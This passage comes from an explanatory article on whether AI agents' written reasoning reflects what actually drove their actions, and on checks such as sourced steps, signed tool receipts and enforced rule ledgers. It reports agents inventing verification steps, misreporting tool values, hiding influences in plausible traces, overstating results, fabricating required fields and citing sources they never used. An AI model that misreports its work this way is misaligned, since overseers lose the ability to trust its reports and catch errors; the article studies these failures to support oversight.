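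*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar swap with agents that move files. Each pair of histories differed in whether a particular file was locked. When the history showed the file as locked and the reasoning was written for that history, the agents never moved it. When the same history was combined with reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104.

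GPT-4o knew about climate change before it read the question, but these file-moving agents could not have known from training whether a file was locked. The invoice agent also relies on facts it could not have learned in training. But a transplant shows only that written reasoning can steer an action, not that the reasoning an agent writes unprompted contains everything that steered its action.

### Changing a fact in the input

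A third test changes what the agent reads instead of editing its trace. For example, a reviewer could delete the delivery note from a test copy of the warehouse system and run the agent again from the start. The reviewer would also need several full runs on the unchanged data to see how much the agent's behavior varies anyway. But the test doesn't require access to the raw reasoning, so it also works with commercial models whose developers publish only summaries of it.

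| Trace without the delivery note | Decision | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that no delivery is on record | Hold | The fact affected both the trace and the decision |
| Reports that no delivery is on record | Approve | The step is grounded, but the decision did not depend on it |
| Still claims that the warehouse confirmed delivery | Approve | The agent invented the step or misread the result |
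| Does not mention delivery | Hold | The fact affected the decision, but the trace leaves it out |

Even the first outcome leaves some doubt, because the model might have responded directly to the empty result without relying on the sentence it wrote about it. Distinguishing these two possibilities requires keeping the tool result fixed and changing only the text, as in the experiment with the locked files.

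The last row resembles a finding from *Correct but Incomplete*, in which Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie tested models with planted hints. They asked six open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 450 questions in science, arithmetic and general facts, with and without the correct answer presented as the user's guess. The hint raised every model's accuracy on every dataset. For each model, they then took 30 cases in which a wrong answer had become right, and one of them read all 180 explanations. Depending on the model, 90% to 100% of the explanations never acknowledged the guess. Between 36% and 59% of those explanations were still valid derivations of the answer, so a careful reader would have found nothing wrong with them.

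Richards and colleagues present this as proof that such explanations exist, not as an estimate of how common they are. The sample contains only flipped answers, and the study had no control with an irrelevant guess. Some answers may have flipped because the prompt was worded differently, especially on the yes-or-no questions, where any flip from a wrong answer produces the right one.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute the usual reading of hint tests. They argue that a trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a written account has to compress a computation spread across the whole model. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the traces that a hint test had flagged counted as faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they had a larger budget for reasoning.

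This is a reasonable defence of the models, but it doesn't help a reviewer much. If an agent approves an invoice because a note in the file reads "the director wants this paid today", and its trace contains only correct arithmetic, the reviewer needs to know about the note, whatever the omission is called.

### Reading the model's internal state

The most resource-intensive test looks for a decision inside the model before it appears in the text. As a model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from these activations. This requires access to the model's weights, which customers of the large commercial laboratories don't have.

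Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied the method to a decision agents make constantly, whether to call a tool. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. Their best probes predicted whether the model would call a tool from activations recorded before it had written any reasoning. These probes scored above 0.90 for each model on each set of requests, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

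They then subtracted the average activation in cases without a tool call from the average in cases with one, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it was working. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and whether the change pushed toward or away from a tool call. A comparable change in an unrelated direction reversed no decisions.

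The traces often contained arguments for the new decision. In one case, a user asked a model to "play baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. The model normally wrote that it could not play music, but under the intervention it reasoned that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and called the tool.

That trace contains a rationalisation, but the experiment doesn't establish that the model decided first and that the text had no effect on the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the push throughout the reasoning as well as before it, so the altered text may have helped to change the decision. A probe can also pick up a strong initial tendency that reasoning could still overturn. The readings before and after the reasoning agreed in over 80% of cases, so the model may have changed its decision in some of the others.

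### Steps written after the answer has settled

The most detailed measurement of early commitment comes from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Li, Yang and colleagues followed each trace step by step in nine open models on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning and science.

First, a program split the trace into steps. At the end of each step, the researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activations into probabilities for the next word, as if the model had to answer at that moment. They counted the model as internally committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. Separately, they recorded whether the correct answer had appeared in the written text so far. Agreement is then

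agreement = (steps at which the two yes-or-no labels match) / (all steps)

Suppose a trace has ten steps, the internal reading passes 0.3 at step 3, and the answer first appears in the text at step 9. The labels differ on steps 3 through 8, so agreement is 40%. Across all models and benchmarks, agreement averaged 61.9% and varied far more by task than by model family. Llama 3.1 8B had 91.4% agreement on a logic benchmark but 28.0% on a planning benchmark, where Qwen2.5-32B had 4.4%.

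Li and colleagues then sorted 168,302 mismatch events into five overlapping types. The largest, which they call "confabulated steps", made up 58.0% of events. In these, the internal reading has stabilised and barely moves while the model continues writing. Large internal shifts with no counterpart in the text made up 19.9%, and outright contradictions between the reading and the text made up 15.5%.

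They also tested whether the model used the text of these steps. In 1,733 traces with only this type of mismatch, they replaced one such step with text of the same length from a different problem. Accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a neighbouring or random step in the same trace lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The difference is statistically significant but small, and most answers stayed the same whichever single step was replaced.

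The result depends on the task. On the PrOntoQA benchmark, where each logical step builds closely on others, replacing the supposedly idle text lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. In a companion test, Li and colleagues cut traces at the supposedly idle steps and, for comparison, one or two steps away. Cutting at the idle steps gave better answers on simple-answer tasks, by 8 points on one logic benchmark, but made no difference on competition mathematics or graduate-level science.

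The measurement follows only the correct answer, so a model that settles early on a wrong answer doesn't count as committed. The written label is also imperfect, because the correct answer may appear in the text as one option among several before the model has endorsed it.

"Confabulated" here refers to when a sentence was written, not whether it is true. A sentence written after the answer has settled can be true and fully supported by data, while an invented warehouse check can come early and determine the decision. The benchmarks also involved no tools or records that an agent could misreport. The 58.0% is therefore not a rate of invented steps, and the 61.9% does not mean the other 38.1% of steps are false.

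### What traces reflect

Researchers draw very different conclusions from this evidence. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, hold that the meaning of a trace may be incidental to its usefulness. Their best evidence comes from small models trained to find paths through mazes. The training data included the working of a standard search algorithm, so the researchers could check any trace the model produced. When they trained models on working that belonged to different mazes, accuracy stayed high, and it dipped only when they mixed correct and mismatched working. They suggest that a trace acts as an addition to the prompt, PA, that makes a correct solution to task T more likely:

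P(model solves T given T + PA) > P(model solves T given T alone)

This inequality can hold even if PA makes no sense to a reader. If PA looks like human reasoning, people may trust it for the wrong reasons. In a study Kambhampati and colleagues describe, people who saw a trace or a summary of one were more likely to accept answers, including wrong ones. Researchers often take traces at face value too. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using written reasoning also treat it as a way to interpret the model.

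The maze experiments show that a trace can help without being meaningful, but they don't show that large models' traces are meaningless. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a trace may sometimes be interpretable and argue only that users cannot count on it. The locked-file experiment is evidence against extending their view to all agent reasoning, because the content of the text changed the agent's action. Kambhampati and colleagues also treat tool calls differently from the surrounding text, because an outside program must be able to process a call, and the call commits the agent to an action that may be irreversible.

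The opposing view is that traces are informative when a problem is too hard to solve without them. A model that can't reach the answer in one pass has to put its intermediate results somewhere, most obviously in the text. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found support for this in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared how soon a probe could predict the final answer with how soon another model could predict it from the trace.

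On a test of general knowledge, the probe was far ahead from the start. On harder, graduate-level science questions, the two improved at more similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between their rates of improvement fell from 0.417 on the general-knowledge test to 0.012 on the science questions, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For GPT-OSS, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so much of its reasoning still lagged behind its internal state. On the general-knowledge test, DeepSeek-R1 also reconsidered or backtracked about twice as often when the probe was not confident throughout, which suggests that reconsidering and backtracking reflect real uncertainty.

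Li and colleagues' data partly support this. On the same science questions, all nine of their models had agreement between 69.5% and 81.2%. But agreement tended to be lower where written reasoning improved accuracy most. This correlation (−0.42) depends heavily on the planning benchmark, where reasoning helped a lot and agreement was very low, so difficulty alone can't explain when a trace is informative.

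The argument from difficulty has two further weaknesses when applied to agents. First, models need written reasoning for fewer problems than they used to, as GPT-6 Astra's solutions to competition problems without it indicate. Second, the argument concerns only what a model needs to get the right answer. An agent has to check a delivery's status to determine whether it arrived, but it can write "approve" without checking.

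A third position concerns a step's later effects rather than how the model reached its first decision. An agent can read its earlier steps when it chooses later actions, so even a step written as an afterthought may have consequences. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model designed to carry all its earlier reasoning forward from turn to turn and build on it. If such an agent has already decided to approve and adds "the warehouse confirmed delivery" as justification, that sentence is still in its context when it later updates the stock records, and may spread further if the agent saves it to memory. The transplant experiments suggest that the agent would often act on it.

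This is a good reason to check every step, even those that had no effect on the decision they accompany, but it does not make the sentence a better explanation of the approval. The reason also depends on the software keeping earlier reasoning, which some systems delete before each new turn.

Richards and colleagues describe agents' traces as "causal by design" because the agent carried out the recorded steps. That is true of the execution record, but not always of the agent's own account.

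Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, many of them small. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed about the dispute agreed that negative findings from such models may not apply to the newest commercial ones.

### How training could produce such traces

Developers commonly train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a trace and an answer, a program checks the answer, and if it is right, training makes the whole text more likely, including any unsound steps. An invoice agent trained this way would receive full reward for a correct approval even if it invented the delivery check supporting it. If most goods do arrive, inventing the check would usually earn the reward with less work than a real query.

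The evidence that this happens is limited. Kambhampati and colleagues report that rewarding correct answers made the maze models more accurate, even when they had learned from mismatched working, but the validity of their traces stayed very low. This suggests that the reward doesn't repair bad traces, but not that it creates them, because those models had already learned invalid traces. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the chances of this kind of training encouraging faithful traces are "not very high". OpenAI's explanation that o3 made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful involves a system closer to a real agent, but it is a developer's account, not a controlled experiment.

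Boppana and colleagues suggest that rewarding outcomes keeps traces relevant and mostly accurate, since that helps the model get the answer, but provides no incentive for brevity or for revealing that the model has already settled on an answer. They acknowledge that this explains padding better than it explains rationalisation.

Li and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, matching ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Agreement between internal state and text was 10.6 points lower in the reasoning version at 32 billion parameters, 5.6 points higher at 14 billion and almost unchanged at 7 billion. Most of the drop at 32 billion came from one benchmark. The results show no consistent effect, and they don't separate the effect of the reward from that of the rest of the training.

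Some training data contain reasoning written after the action it explains. To prepare examples for a research agent, *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) took recorded sequences of actions and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the thought that precedes each one. Claude saw the action and had to explain why it was reasonable at that point. A model trained on these examples will write its thought before acting, so the thought may well influence the action, even though every example it learned from justified a choice already made.

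## Requiring a source for every step

When an agent invents a step such as "the warehouse confirmed delivery" and cites no source, a reviewer has to search the execution record to find out that no entry matches it. A developer can shift that work to the agent by requiring it to name the entry in a form that a program can look up. This doesn't make the agent more truthful, but some invented steps will fail the lookup and take almost no effort to find.

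### What a checkable step contains

A sourcing instruction has to be more specific than "cite your sources" for a program to enforce it. Under a checkable requirement, the agent makes one claim per step, points to the exact record or passage, gives the value as it appears there, and states the kind of claim. It can also answer "not checked" or "not found".

Limiting each step to one claim matters because a compound sentence can be half right. "The gap is 4.5%, within the 5% tolerance" combines a calculation with a reading of company policy, and each needs its own source. *SAFE* (2026), a framework for checking answers that draw on several documents, sets this limit in the prompt. Each step performs one action, starts with a number and ends with the label "Attribution", "Logical" or "Final Answer", so a program can split the trace into steps and identify each step's type.

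For each step, the agent should name a particular lookup and the field in its result or, for a document, the passage. Naming only "the purchase-order database" is too vague. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a standard format for agents to pass claims and their sources to one another. A citation in this format includes the source's address, a word-for-word excerpt and the time of retrieval. It can also include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the source's contents, so that anyone who fetches the source later can check whether it has changed.

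Copying the value exactly, before any rounding or arithmetic, lets a program compare it with the record. It may also help the agent recall the value later. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studied models that misreport a value already present in their input. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had to recall a value after 1,024 tokens (word fragments) of distracting filler and was right in none of 400 trials. When the experimenters repeated the correct value every 128 tokens, it was right in 399. An agent that copied the value wrongly would be repeating the wrong value, so the software should insert it directly from the tool result where it can.

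"Not checked" means that nobody looked, while "not found" means that a search came back empty. *Generated Context versus Governed State* (Pissarra and Souza, 2026) shows why the difference matters with the example of a patient's allergies. "No known allergies" can end up in the notes because nobody asked, the patient reported none, a test was negative, or the list is in a system the hospital can't reach, and each case calls for a different clinical action. A blank field is ambiguous in the same way, so *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models extract data from documents, treats a field that the model marks as empty differently from one that it leaves out.

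### What each kind of claim needs

| Kind of claim | Example | What the agent must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The purchase order is for 3,800 euros | The lookup, the field and the value as recorded |
| Inference | The gap is 10% | The earlier steps it rests on and the rule or formula |
| Absence | There is no earlier invoice for these goods | Where it searched, for what, over which period, and the result |
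| Judgement | The supplier's explanation is plausible | A label marking it as a judgement, and the steps it draws on |

Kadaboina's format records the premises, conclusion and named method of each inference in separate fields. If the method is a formula or a fixed decision rule, a program can repeat the inference and always get the same result. If a language model has to decide whether the conclusion follows, an auditor can only rerun the check and see whether the verdicts agree, because commercial models don't give identical outputs even at their most predictable settings. Each check ends in "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable".

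Pissarra and Souza add that an inference can be no stronger than the report it rests on, and that a prediction must never later be recorded as an observation. Their rule addresses cases like the silent-audio investigation, where one agent reported another's guess as a finding.

When an agent claims that something is absent, the evidence of what it searched should come from the execution record, not from the agent's description of its search. In their file-review experiments, Smyth and colleagues explicitly asked the agents to report how they scoped the review, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. A filename or a command in the record does not establish the scope, because neither shows that the agent received any of the file's contents.

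Labelling a step as a judgement doesn't verify it. As Kadaboina acknowledges, no lookup can settle whether a loan applicant is creditworthy, though a program can check that the income figure matches the file and that the lender applied its stated rule. An agent could also misuse the label, for example by replacing a missing delivery check with a "judgement" that the goods had probably arrived. The developer should therefore decide in advance which steps must be observations.

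### Signed tool receipts

A pointer helps only if the agent can't invent the record it points to. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the software issues a signed receipt every time a tool runs. The receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and key facts such as names and prices. The software computes the signature from the receipt and a secret key. The model sees the tool's output and the receipt's identifier but never the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened.

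The model tags each claim in its answer with a kind and a receipt identifier. The software looks up the receipt, checks the signature and compares the contents with the claim. An observation must match the recorded count and facts, and a claim that a search found nothing must match a count of zero. In Basu's published layout, the signature covers the hashes but not the count or the extracted facts, so a developer should sign those too or recompute them from the stored output.

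Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a deliberately inserted error. The detection rates were:

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
| Claim that a search found nothing when it had results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact from a tool result | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as something the tool returned | 82.3% |
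| Citation of a source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

It also raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios. The detection rates would probably be lower in real use, because Basu inserted errors by rule, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", and real errors can be subtler. Catching an inference presented as fact also depends partly on the model labelling its own claims correctly.

Depending on the model, 85% to 92% of responses included the required tags, and the software treated the rest as unsupported. Unsupported claims were still correct 71.2% of the time, so a missing source is a reason to check a claim, not evidence that it is false.

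A receipt proves that a tool ran and what it returned, but not that the agent read the result correctly. In the invoice case, the purchase-order lookup would have a genuine receipt, and only comparing the values would expose the 4,000. A receipt also can't show that the agent looked up the right order or that the database was correct.

ZeroClaw Labs' *Tool Receipts* documents a version of the scheme in working agent software, with further limits. The key lasts only until the program restarts, after which nobody can verify the old receipts. Outsiders can never verify them because they don't have the key. An auditor who reviews the invoice six months later would need a lasting key or another kind of signature. Receipts also don't force an agent to use a tool. If it never queries the warehouse, there is no receipt, and the software has to detect that one is missing.

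### The invoice trace in the required form

Here is the original invoice trace, in which the agent approved 4,180 euros against an order for 3,800, rewritten with one claim per step.

| Step | Kind | Source the agent gives | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The invoice is for 4,180 euros | Observation | Invoice, total | Matches |
| 2. The order is for 4,000 euros | Observation | Purchase-order lookup, total | Rejected: the record has 3,800 |
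| 3. The gap is 4.5% | Inference | Steps 1 and 2; gap divided by order value | The sum is right, but step 2 failed |
| 4. The tolerance is 5% | Observation | Payment policy | Matches |
| 5. The gap is within the tolerance | Inference | Steps 3 and 4 | Fails with step 3 |
| 6. The warehouse confirmed delivery | Observation | None | Rejected: no receipt for a warehouse query |
| 7. There is no duplicate invoice | Absence | Ledger search, current month, no results | The search took place, but covered one month |
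| 8. Approve | Inference | Steps 5, 6 and 7; payment rule | Refused |

The wrong order value and the missing delivery check are immediately visible, and a program can find both. The steps calculated from the order value also fail. If the agent had filled in the form honestly, it would have written "not checked" beside the delivery step, and the program would still have refused the approval because the delivery check was missing.

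The narrow search for duplicates is harder to catch. The record shows its scope, but a program can reject the step only if the payment rule specifies how far back the search must go. Otherwise, a reviewer has to notice that one month is too short.

The delivery step fails even if every claim in the example is true, because the agent has no warehouse query to cite.

Other faults would go unnoticed. The agent might copy 3,800 correctly from the wrong purchase order, or the order database might contain a mistake. A delivery note might cover half the goods while the agent reports a full delivery. Running the query again would expose some of these faults, but the completed form doesn't. The form also can't show whether the agent had decided to approve before filling it in. Well-formed records can still contain many wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models whose output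 followed the required structure more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of individual values wrong.

### Testing whether the cited text supports the claim

A program can compare 3,800 with 4,000, but it can't easily decide whether "2 of 4 pallets received" supports the claim that the goods arrived. Karim and colleagues use a second model, the verifier, to judge whether the cited text supports a claim. In their audited traces, each step consists of a claim, labels for the passages it cites and, optionally, the agent's confidence. The verifier labels the claim as entailed by the text, contradicted by it, not in the context, or unverifiable. A separate component then derives the answer from only the verified steps.

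The verifier might accept a claim because it sounds plausible, whatever the passage says. To test for this, Karim and colleagues replace the cited text with a placeholder and ask again. Let p₀ be the verifier's probability that the claim has support when the text is missing, p₁ its probability when the text is there, and o the agent's stated confidence. The test compares two quantities:

required evidence = D(o ‖ p₀)  
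observed evidence = D(p₁ ‖ p₀)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability is from another:

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A step fails if the observed evidence is less than the required evidence.

Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the goods arrived. The verifier gives the claim a probability of 0.5 without the delivery note and 0.8 with it. Then

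required evidence = 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.5) ≈ 0.71 bits  
observed evidence = 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

The step fails because the note provides less than half of the evidence that the agent's confidence requires. It would have passed if the agent had stated a confidence of 0.8. When o and p₁ are both above p₀, the test only checks whether the agent is more confident than the verifier, because D increases as its first probability rises further above its second.

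The formula has two weaknesses. It ignores direction, so a note that lowered the verifier's probability from 0.5 to 0.02 would count as 0.86 bits of evidence, and the step would pass unless the verdict was "contradicted". A claim that the verifier already rates as likely can also pass with almost no support from its source. For example, a stated confidence of 0.95 would pass even if the verifier's probability rose only from 0.94 to 0.96. It therefore makes sense to check the difference between p₁ and p₀ as well.

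Karim and colleagues tried the audit with a fixed confidence target of 0.75. In an artificial recall task with 2,048 tokens between the value and the question, Mistral-7B's answers were right 99.5% of the time when the trace passed and 63.7% when it failed. With 1,024 tokens between them, the audit flagged 45% of the traces, but 97% of the flagged answers were right. On reading-comprehension questions, only 21% to 25% of traces passed. Answers were right 81% to 83% of the time when the trace passed and about 60% when it failed. Passing is informative, but on these questions a reviewer would have to look at about three traces in four, and most of their answers would be correct.

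The audit does not measure causal faithfulness. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a model could produce a valid-looking trace by rationalising afterwards, and a citation that fits a claim may have played no part in producing it.

### Letting only verified steps reach the decision

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) tested whether it is enough to show an agent a record of which steps passed and ask for a decision. The agents in the test check public records against a set of requirements. In the main example, a report of a software vulnerability is ready for investigation if it has a description and either a link to a published advisory or both a severity rating and an advisory that a curator has reviewed.

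Before the agent checks anything, the PRIME system fixes which combinations of evidence are sufficient for a conclusion, so a failed check can't lead to a change in the rules. A ledger outside the agent's control lists each condition as unknown, true or false. When the agent asks to report a conclusion, the software allows it only if the ledger contains a complete combination that justifies the conclusion.

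On 480 tasks, an ordinary tool-using agent based on Qwen2.5-32B reported unjustified conclusions 13.0% of the time. When Khosravi and Huo also showed it the rules and its own ledger and told it to verify, the rate rose to 26.7%. In 67 cases, the agent reported a conclusion that the failed checks in its ledger had already ruled out. Part of the increase may come from the agent answering more often, since it reported a conclusion on 99% of the tasks that supported one, up from 59%.

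The rate was zero when the software enforced the rules. The design guaranteed this, because the benchmark scored conclusions by the same rules that PRIME enforced. The more useful finding is that giving the agent the information did not work as well as enforcing the rules.

When unjustified conclusions were refused, agents often settled for a weaker conclusion than they could still have reached. On a scale where 100 means always reaching the strongest possible conclusion, refusal alone scored 30.1. Directing the agent to the most promising unfinished checks raised the score to 45.5, and having the software run those checks raised it to 59.2, the highest score these tasks allowed. In the invoice example, the software would refuse the approval, point out that delivery is still unknown, and run the warehouse query if the agent doesn't.

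The protection depends on the quality of the ledger and the rules. When a model's reading of a text replaced some of the exact lookups, unjustified conclusions reappeared in 4.6% of tasks. Requiring a second judgement that agreed with the first cut this to 0.8%. In another test, a model wrote the rules from a US regulation on reporting clinical-trial results. Of 70 unsupported conclusions, 55 involved a type of deadline extension that the model had left out of the rules.

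### Claims in research reports

Unlike an invoice rule, which has a handful of conditions, a research agent's report may contain dozens of claims that draw on conflicting papers, and no fixed rule determines what it should conclude. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that such reports need claim-level auditability. This means an independent reviewer can verify each claim with far less effort than it took to produce, using only the report, its cited sources and a structured record of how they connect.

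That record is a network of sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a supporting link also has a strength between 0 and 1. Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim strongly enough to pass a set threshold.
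- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

An agent can easily satisfy coverage alone by attaching a real paper to every sentence, whether or not the paper supports it. Soundness is meant to catch this. Contradiction transparency is the hardest to measure because it requires a list of all the conflicts, including any the agent missed.

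The main example is The AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana. One of its projects aimed to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. The new method was more accurate but needed 23% more computation, yet the report presented it as an improvement in efficiency. Outside evaluators spent hours with the code and logs working out what had happened. The logs recorded which experiments had run, but not why the agent had treated accuracy as efficiency.

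Rasheed and colleagues conclude that the system should record the links between evidence and claims while the agent is writing, because nobody can recover them reliably afterwards. They support this with an argument and an illustrative example, not an experiment. The network of links would make it easy to see that a claim about efficiency rested only on accuracy figures. But any explanation the agent gave for a link would be more text from the same model, and could be invented like any other step.

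### What the requirement costs

The most obvious drawback is length. The invoice trace grew from four claims to eight steps. The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes DREAMS, an agent that runs simulations of materials under similar requirements. Before each tool call, the agent has to write two or three sentences justifying every setting and identify the study the call belongs to. In one run, the model that checked these records used 515,887 of 4,990,911 tokens, about a tenth of the total, not counting the extra text the agent had to write.

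The developers limit the burden by having a person mark the settings that affect the answer most. Only those settings need a reference to an earlier result, and the software checks that the result exists and that its value matches. An invoice system could likewise require full sources only for the claims that determine payment. Rasheed and colleagues answer the objection about extra work by pointing to the hours that experts spend untangling a bad report. That argument is persuasive for research and large payments, but less so for decisions that are easy to reverse.

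More seriously, a form with required fields can cause the inventions it is supposed to prevent. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models social media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but not the replies themselves, then asked how people were reacting. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in prose, but in every trial when a form required it to choose a sentiment, list themes and give a representative quote. Ten of the thirteen models invented reactions in every trial with that form.

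When models were allowed to answer "insufficient evidence", GPT-5.5's rate of invented answers fell to zero and Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at 9%. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 still invented answers in 90% of trials, and the nine open models did so in 60% to 100%. Developers therefore need to allow "not checked" as an answer, but they also have to test whether their chosen model uses it by giving it records that lack the answer. A written instruction is not a reliable substitute, because telling models not to infer sentiment made no difference for four of the six that Usman tested with the required form.

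Whether a model invents an answer also depends on the type of field. Given support tickets with no transcript of the customer's call, GPT-5.5 picked a sentiment from the fixed list in all 20 trials, but each time it wrote in the free-text quote field that no quote was available. Fixed lists are convenient for programs, but each one needs an option for missing evidence. Some models avoided inventing an answer by refusing to fill in the form. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in all 40 trials with the required form, which is honest, but the software waiting for the data would handle the refusal like a crash.

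In the invoice form, a required field for a delivery-note number would put the same pressure on the agent, but the software can look up an invented number and reject it, which it can't do with an invented reason. The DREAMS developers tested their checking model against 83 deliberate fakes, including made-up values passed through a calculator to make their origin look legitimate, and justifications for shortcuts that the situation didn't allow. The most balanced of the five models they tried as checkers approved 3 of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1 of 62 legitimate results. People created those fakes to fool the checker, but an agent under pressure to complete a "reason" field can produce the same kind of text without trying to deceive anyone.

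## Citations attached after the claim was made

In the invoice trace, the agent writes that the payment tolerance is 5% and cites the payment policy, which does set it at 5%, so the step passes. But if 5% is a common tolerance that appeared often in the model's training data, the agent could have written the figure from memory and then cited the policy because that is the obvious place for such a figure. The policy would still support the number, but the citation would misrepresent where the agent got it. Such a citation is post-rationalised, meaning it was chosen to fit a claim that had already been made.

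### Correct citations and faithful citations

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones, which earlier work often treated as the same. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages relevant to a question and the model writes an answer that cites them. A citation is correct if the passage supports the statement. It is faithful if the passage was also among those retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement.

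In one example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One retrieved passage says so, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that took the answer from the first passage will cite it, but so may a model that already had the answer and then looked for a passage that agreed. In that case the two outputs will be identical. The second model might instead cite the nightlife passage because it contains the word "Berlin", and only then could a reader see that something was wrong.

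Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition. The first alters the relevant information in the cited passage, which should lead the model to change its statement or turn to other evidence. The second adds irrelevant text, and if the answer stays the same, the citation should stay where it was.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it simple questions twice, once with a relevant passage and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which of them switched the citation on or off. One important early signal was that the same name appeared in the passage and the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The model's representation of the answer itself was not among the most decisive. They conclude that the decision to cite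 can run alongside the production of the answer instead of following from it. The evidence covers one model and single-fact questions, but it shows how a model could cite the right passage without having taken the answer from it.

### Changing a value in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, applied the first test on a large scale. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, they counted the claim as coming from the passages, and if it repeated the original, from memory. They discarded answers that contained both values or neither, but later counted an answer as coming from the passages if it gave the false value while objecting to it.

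Researchers edited passages about the Seljuk Empire to say that it began in 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote that the empire began in 1037, and cited two of the edited passages. Given other edited passages, the same model wrote that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967, which is wrong but does come from the source it cited.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
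| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to 89–100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages. A citation from these models is therefore almost no evidence that the passage supplied the claim.

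The rates depend heavily on how the experimenters edit the text. In the table, they moved dates by 18 to 40 years. When they moved them by only two to five years, the rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. When they moved them by 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. The figures from the smallest change are the best guide, because it is sensible for a model to reject an impossible date. An earlier version of the test had also left the original value in passage titles, where the model could read it. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

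In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, gave the false value from the edited source along with the value from its training, and flagged that the source looked wrong. A reader would learn more from such an answer than from either value alone.

Even a well-chosen edit shows only whether the model follows its memory or the passage when the two disagree. In ordinary use they usually agree, and a model that would have followed a contradicting passage may still have written the claim from memory. The true share of claims written from memory could therefore be higher than the test suggests.

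### What a support check can't see

Abbas and colleagues then tried to find the memory claims with an entailment checker, a model trained to predict whether one text implies another. They measured how often it rated a random memory claim as less supported than a random claim from the passages. Guessing would score 0.5, and the checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 across the six models. Three other checkers did not do reliably better.

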